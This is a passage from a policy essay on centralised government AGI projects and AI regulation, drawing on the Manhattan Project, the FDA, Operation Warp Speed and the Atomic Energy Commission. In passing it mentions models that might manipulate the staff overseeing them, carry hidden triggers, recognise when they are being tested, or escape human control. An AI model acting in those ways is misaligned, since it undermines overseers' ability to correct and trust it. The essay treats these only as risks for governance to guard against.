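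The director of an alignment programme would not have such clear measurements. If one agency paid for most of the field and misjudged which research was promising, the researchers it turned down would have few other funders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, but this helps only if the director does not close slow teams too early. The Genesis Mission, the US AI-for-science programme, has divided its money among 278 projects, but Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that some scientists worry its practice of cutting projects after a short trial will harm long-term research.

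Several independent funders would protect better than one well-designed agency. A government could give money to universities, charities and foreign partners that choose their own projects.

### Who would control the models

Aschenbrenner thinks a government would be a safer owner of superintelligence than a company. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have kept the American military from seizing power, but he thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) also wants to take AI away from its current owners, whom he calls "oligarchs".

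Checks on a government depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. A general who wants to stage a coup, for example, needs soldiers to take part. If AI agents did the planning, hacking and fighting, the few officials instructing them would need far less cooperation from other people. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that a superintelligence would have to obey moral or constitutional principles over its operators' orders, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it would.

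In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson guess that centralising development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. The danger would be greatest if the first project pulled far ahead. Its leaders might hand power back to others, but "that would be the project's choice", according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*.

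### Whether one project could slow down more easily

The best argument for a single project is that it could pause for longer without losing its lead. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of an American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The company can pause for two months before it loses first place, but if the American companies merged, they could pause for six.

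A single project could also set one rule for when to pause. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* contrasts this with Anthropic's safety policy at the time, which let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it.

A government that can slow down may still not want to. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany fell. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American leadership in AI as a matter of national security lets the Trump administration oppose any slowdown as dangerous. But competing companies have sometimes paused on their own. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. A merger would therefore make the most difference to long pauses, which a single company could not sustain.

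Hadshar and Davidson think a larger American lead might calm the race with China, or might prompt China to speed up.

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of a US national project as high for loss of control, war and permanent authoritarian rule, and low for misuse by terrorists and other outsiders. They rate today's light regulation as high for loss of control and misuse, and medium for the other two. On their ratings, a national project would reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risks of war and authoritarian rule, and the risk of loss of control would stay high. These are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt. Someone who expected a national project to use its lead for long pauses would rate loss of control lower.

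### Seven protective features

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* asks how to make a government-led AGI project less dangerous if one happens. It takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Hastings-Woodhouse drew ideas from semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and from nuclear regulation, aviation and car manufacturing. The paper does not give the number of interviews, so it is hard to judge how widely experts support each idea.

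| Feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Reporting of dangers | Regular reports, extra ones when computing grows or a listed ability appears, and protected channels for dissent |
| Pause rules | Any technical employee can halt a training run; longer halts need senior approval |
| Board | Civilian experts whom Congress empowers to approve or block training and internal use |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work; another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage |
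| Geopolitics division | Staff separate from the developers track rivals and plan for crises such as theft of weights or an attempted coup |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey a treaty limiting AI |
| Plan for automated research | Limits on the authority of AI agents, and a list of safety work for them to do |

Under the proposal, an employee who wanted to stop a training run would need to contact only one official. While on duty, that official would stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. After a pause, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case before continuing.

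The paper assumes that AGI could be extremely dangerous, that losing control of it would be irreversible, and that the United States should stop autocratic states from using it to dominate the world. Its proposal also depends on political leaders accepting a board that can refuse them. The nuclear weapons safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse uses as one model can demand access and answers, but the Energy Department can reject its advice.

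Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025. A project that followed the rules would therefore probably have to stop before it reached AGI. Stopping would be sensible, but leaders who had started the project to win a race would be under great pressure to change the rules.

The features would give worried staff more influence than Franck and Szilard had, but only over questions of technical safety, which the board would rule on. Others would decide how to use AI, so a dispute like the one in 1945 over how to use a working weapon would fall outside the board's authority. Hastings-Woodhouse also leaves the concentration of power mostly outside the paper's scope, apart from the plan for a coup.

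### Safety research without frontier models

A programme limited to safety research would avoid most of these dangers. It would not build a superintelligence that could frighten a rival or a powerful AI that officials could misuse. It could publish most of its results, except for details that would help attackers, and Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used the published results too. The research could still make models more capable, and a dominant funder could still back the wrong approach. A government could reduce the first danger by starting with work such as protecting model weights, and the second by sharing decisions among several funders.

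Samuel Hammond's plan is meant for safety, but it would still train very large models in government data centres. China could not tell from satellite pictures whether the researchers inside were studying dangerous failures or trying to win a race, so the plan would also carry the dangers of a state AGI project.

A research programme could also change its purpose. When Germany surrendered, the Manhattan Project had staff, factories and an almost finished bomb, and officials had another enemy to use the bomb against. A future president could similarly use a large data centre built for safety experiments to race to build more powerful AI. Congress could make this harder by limiting how much computing the programme may use for any one training run, and by giving its researchers access to companies' models so that they don't need to build their own. But the limit on computing would prevent researchers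 from studying the failures of very powerful models before companies built them, which was Hammond's main reason for proposing the project.

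## Running a research programme and an approval agency together

A safety research programme that builds no frontier models would have no power over the companies that do. If its researchers found a reliable way to detect hidden triggers in a model, a developer could choose not to use it. An approval agency could require every developer to run the test, but it would not learn how to design the test by refusing applications.

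### How public research gave the FDA its tests

When Congress demanded well-controlled drug studies in 1962, researchers already knew how to run them, partly because governments had paid them to find out. Britain's Medical Research Council published its randomised trial of streptomycin, a tuberculosis drug, in 1948. In 1955 the US National Cancer Institute began a national programme to test chemicals against cancer. Many of the chemicals were highly poisonous, so its researchers worked in steps. They found a dose that patients could tolerate, looked for signs that tumours shrank, and only then compared the drug with existing treatment. The FDA drew on this work for the phased trials it wrote into its rules in 1963.

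A drug company had little reason to develop better testing methods for everyone, since its own product might be the first to fail them. An AI developer faces the same problem if it invents an evaluation that can expose a fault in every current model, including its own.

Public money can also pay for a trial that no company wants. In the late 1980s, one such trial showed that two drugs for irregular heartbeats were dangerous. Of the 755 patients who took either drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The federal institute that ran the trial could only publish this result, but the FDA could restrict the drugs' labels, and did so after the first deaths came to light.

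Research depends on regulation too. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the US government ran a mission programme and an approval process at the same time for the same product, a coronavirus vaccine. Scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January. On May 15 the health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. According to the health department's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, officials picked 14 candidates from more than 100 and planned to narrow them to about seven.

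They ended up with six main candidates, which used three technologies in case one failed. One of these, messenger RNA (mRNA), gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, and nobody had yet used it in a licensed vaccine. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that each candidate also had to be able to enter a large final trial by November 2020 and reach 100 million doses by mid-2021.

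| Company | Main federal support announced by mid-December 2020 | FDA emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | $4.1 billion for development, trials and 200 million doses | December 18, 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $456 million for development, then about $1 billion for 100 million doses | February 2021 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion for 100 million doses | July 2022 |
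| AstraZeneca | Up to $1.2 billion for at least 300 million doses | Never |
| Sanofi/GSK | About $2 billion for about 100 million doses | Never |

These contracts total about $12.3 billion. Roughly a quarter of that went to two vaccines that Americans never used outside trials. The Congressional Research Service (2020) also lists $38 million for an early-stage Merck vaccine. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, including the cost of distribution. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) puts the programme's vaccine orders at $29.2 billion, which apparently includes later purchases.

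### What the money sped up and what the FDA still required

A vaccine company normally finishes one phase of trials and studies the results before it pays for the next, because the later phases are the most expensive. Under Warp Speed the phases overlapped. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing its phase II data and preparing for phase III, although the review alone might normally take six months. Every company that had reached phase III by January 2021 had started it before its phase I trial was complete.

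The government also paid companies to make vaccine on a large scale before anyone knew whether it worked. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money, but no patient would receive the doses. HHS described this as raising "the financial risk, but not the product risk". *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes a shared network of trial sites and laboratories that used similar protocols for different vaccines so that researchers could compare the results.

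Some of the time saved came from flexibility about evidence. At least half the companies began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They ran these studies alongside the trials or relied on data from other vaccines made with the same technology. Every company still tested its vaccine on a small group before giving it to thousands of people.

The final trials were far larger than most drug trials. Pfizer's included 43,548 people, according to the review article *COVID‐19*, and Moderna's included 30,000, according to *mRNA-Based Vaccine for COVID-19*. On October 6, 2020, the FDA published its expectations for the evidence. Trials had to follow at least half their participants for two months after the last dose and provide safety data on "well over 3,000 vaccine recipients". The agency also wanted to see at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, to help check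 that vaccination did not make the disease worse.

The two-month rule made authorisation before the November election unlikely, and the White House had reportedly blocked the guidance. The FDA released its advice in briefing papers for a public meeting, then published the full guidance hours later (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*). In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior FDA vaccine officials, wrote that confidence in a vaccine would depend on the rigour of such criteria.

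Among participants in Pfizer's trial with no sign of earlier infection, 8 of the 18,198 who received the vaccine fell ill, compared with 162 of the 18,325 who received a placebo. The vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases. The FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour, and the agency authorised it the next day, three weeks after the company's request (Mezher 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*). The authorisation came just under seven months after Warp Speed launched and 11 months after scientists published the virus's sequence. Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*.

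An emergency authorisation is easier to get than full approval. The FDA had to find that the vaccine "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweighed its risks. Full approval typically requires six months of safety data. The agency could revoke the authorisation, and it expected Pfizer to continue the trial and apply for full approval. Pfizer won full approval in August 2021.

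Monitoring after authorisation also mattered. In April 2021 federal officials paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of unusual blood clots among nearly 7 million doses. A trial that vaccinated 20,000 people and found no such clots could have shown only that the rate was probably below about 1 in 7,000.

Warp Speed missed its production target. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal. They had trouble finding factories, trained staff and supplies, and could not get them immediately even with extra money.

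It is hard to say how much of the speed came from the programme itself. PolitiFact noted that Pfizer, which finished first, had been promised a purchase but received no federal money for development. Nagar and colleagues point out that demand for a vaccine was already enormous, and that decades of public research had helped produce the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. They also describe a $1.5 billion commitment, launched in 2007, to buy pneumococcal vaccines. It led companies to make many more doses of existing vaccines, but only one new vaccine appeared. Guaranteed purchases may therefore increase production more than they encourage discovery.

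The epidemic also sped up the trials. Pfizer's result was based on 170 cases of illness, which built up quickly because so many people were catching the virus. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long.

### A Warp Speed for AI

The economist Sebastien Laye proposed a similar programme in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He wanted the government to set benchmarks, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect companies from spies. The programme would aim to build an AI system that could do ten years of AI research in one year, and he was certain that the right effort would produce such a system within a year.

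Laye's plan copies Warp Speed's government push for faster progress, which is the part of that programme AI needs least. Investors already pay for faster progress in AI, so a government push would add little incentive. The plan also has no counterpart to the FDA. Its benchmarks would show when an AI system was powerful enough to count as a success, but nobody would need permission to use it.

A safety programme could copy Warp Speed more closely if it chose a product that someone could test. One candidate comes from Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, who proposes a national effort to reach the highest of several defined levels of security for AI systems. Alignment is a much harder case:

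| Part of Warp Speed | Protecting model weights | Aligning a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | A data centre that can keep out the most capable states | A training method that makes models reliably honest |
| Trial | Expert attackers spend months trying to steal dummy weights | Tests that a model might recognise |
| Guaranteed purchase | The government orders several centres in advance and pays if the design passes | A prize, though researchers disagree about what should win it |
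| Approval | Only such centres may hold the most capable models | Developers must use the method once good evidence supports it |

The purchase guarantee would need more care with secure data centres than it did with vaccines. The vaccine trial measured whether people fell ill, and Pfizer could not make its vaccine look better by studying that measure, but a company building a secure data centre could study the test attackers' usual methods and defend only against those. The government could keep some of the attacks secret and hold back part of the payment until the centre had resisted new ones for several years.

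The Institute for Progress suggests other products a government could pay for before the dangers they address arrive, including automated repair of software in critical infrastructure and faster vaccine discovery. These are good candidates because a tester can check a repaired program or a new vaccine without judging an AI model's motives.

Emergency authorisation could also be useful for AI. The June 2026 order already lets developers share a model early with operators of critical infrastructure. An agency could turn this access into a temporary licence, provided the developer kept testing the model for general release.

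Warp Speed would be a poor model for how long the programme should last. *Maintaining Warp Speed* criticises it for being temporary, reactive and specific to COVID-19. Once the first vaccines were ready, Warp Speed turned from research to buying and distributing them, and neglected future needs. An AI programme that closed after its first success would leave the regulator with tests designed for older models.

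### The Atomic Energy Commission

After the Second World War, Congress transferred the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for continuing to make weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over regulation, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible".

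The AEC could hardly regulate reactors without the scientists who developed them, because few other people understood the technology. Congress had also told the AEC to create a nuclear industry, and strict rules could stop that industry's growth. The NRC's *History* describes the AEC as trying to protect the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

The conflict appeared early. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers doubted that anyone knew enough to guarantee the safety of a new type of reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC let construction begin anyway and withheld the advisers' report. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring the AEC to publish such reports. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

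The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) handled both research and regulation, but its regulators did not always get the research they needed. In 1971, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. The AEC's regulatory staff wanted more research on such questions, but another division controlled the money and cared more about developing a new kind of reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own experts questioned the cooling rules the agency was defending.

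By then the AEC had lost much of the public's trust, and a federal court had ruled in 1971 that it was not properly applying a new environmental law. After the 1973 oil crisis, supporters of nuclear power also wanted a change, so that one agency could concentrate on developing energy. Congress split the AEC in October 1974, with a final House vote of 372 to 1. The NRC took over civilian safety, with its own research office, while the weapons work and energy research went to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

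After a 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived inside the NRC despite the split. A reactor had partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators mistakenly cut back the cooling water. Much the same sequence had begun at an Ohio plant in 1977, without serious damage, but nobody had warned the operators in Pennsylvania. The NRC responded to the accident by setting up an office to analyse incidents at working plants.

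Later critics accused the NRC of too much caution. Utilities cancelled nearly every reactor they ordered after 1973, though weak growth in electricity demand and high interest rates were also to blame. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to make sure its work did not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An agency with no duty to promote an industry is freer to be strict, but it has the FDA's problem of unequal blame, because people hold it responsible for accidents and seldom for power stations that were never built.

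### Which jobs an AI agency should combine

The Atomic Energy Commission's history is a stronger argument against combining regulation with promoting an industry than against combining it with research. A regulator needs its own money for research on tests, because otherwise it has to rely on research that others chose for other purposes.

In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and do related research, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements earlier. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports. Combining these roles is tolerable while CAISI can only advise. If CAISI could block a model, the Secretary of Commerce would be responsible both for blocking it and for helping its maker win customers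 abroad.

Some proposals would increase that tension. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger CAISI whose independent assessments would help "drive widespread adoption" of AI. Honest tests may well increase adoption, just as FDA approval persuades doctors to prescribe a drug. But if Congress judged CAISI by how many people adopt AI, its staff would have a reason to play down bad results. Under an advocacy group's plan, reported by Godoy (2026), CAISI would develop mandatory requirements and a permanent office elsewhere in the Commerce Department would enforce them. That separates the two jobs but leaves both under a department that promotes the industry.

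Britain's AI Security Institute has a milder version of the problem. It belongs to a department that also wants the AI industry to grow, and OpenAI helps fund its Alignment Project. These ties matter little for a research fund, but the institute could not credibly decide whether to approve OpenAI's models while taking the company's money.

A better arrangement would be an independent regulator with its own budget for research on tests, and a separate body that funds alignment research. Experts are scarce, so the two would probably have to share some. Barring people from reviewing any model whose safety methods they helped develop or fund could prevent the worst conflicts of interest.

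### Building the system in stages

The first step would be to require developers to register their most capable models and report serious incidents. They should also report roughly how often people use each model, so that officials can calculate failure rates. Aviation offers a precedent for getting honest reports. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which, unlike their regulator, has no power to punish them.

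Researchers could then check which tests would have predicted the incidents. A test would become a standard once separate laboratories obtained the same results with it and those results matched what happened in real use. With standards in place, the government could add a veto for selected risks, probably starting with hacking and the theft of weights, where success or failure is easiest to see. The early stages are the lighter rules that Carpenter and Ezell recommend, and regulators could use them to learn how to define the systems they regulate, run informative tests and catch developers who do not comply.

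The history of medicine does not fit this order perfectly. Carpenter and Ezell note that a 1902 law gave the government something like a veto over vaccines, decades before it had one over ordinary drugs. Congress passed that law after contaminated products killed children. A narrow veto can therefore come early if the danger is obvious and inspectors know what to look for.

Going in stages leaves time for a catastrophe to happen. Carpenter and Ezell objected to gradual regulation because a catastrophe might be hard to recover from. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, while AI models went from failing to break into a weakly defended test network to breaking into a hardened one in about eight months.

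Suppose the four stages took eight years and the chance of a catastrophe was 1 percent a year. The chance of a catastrophe during those eight years, before the veto began, would be about 7.7 percent. An immediate veto that halved the yearly risk would cut that to 3.9 percent. If poor tests meant that the veto removed only a tenth of the yearly risk, the chance would fall only to 7.0 percent, and good models would still face delays. The objection is therefore strongest for dangers that regulators can already recognise. An early veto would do much less about misalignment, which regulators do not yet know how to measure.

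A government could shorten the wait by overlapping the stages, as Warp Speed did, hiring reviewers and drafting standards while researchers were still working on the tests. Congress could grant the veto power at the start and let it take effect for each risk as soon as an adequate test existed. Some of the staff and rules would turn out to be useless, just as some of the vaccine did, but that waste would be small compared with the harm from delaying hiring until the research was finished.

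Overlap would still leave a gap before the first tests were ready. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act could cover part of it. Congress could also pass a rule that automatically shifted the burden of proof to the developer if a model reached a specified level of hacking ability before the standards were finished. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards worked before releasing the model. The rule should expire after two or three years unless Congress renewed it, because it would have been written before officials knew which tests predicted harm.
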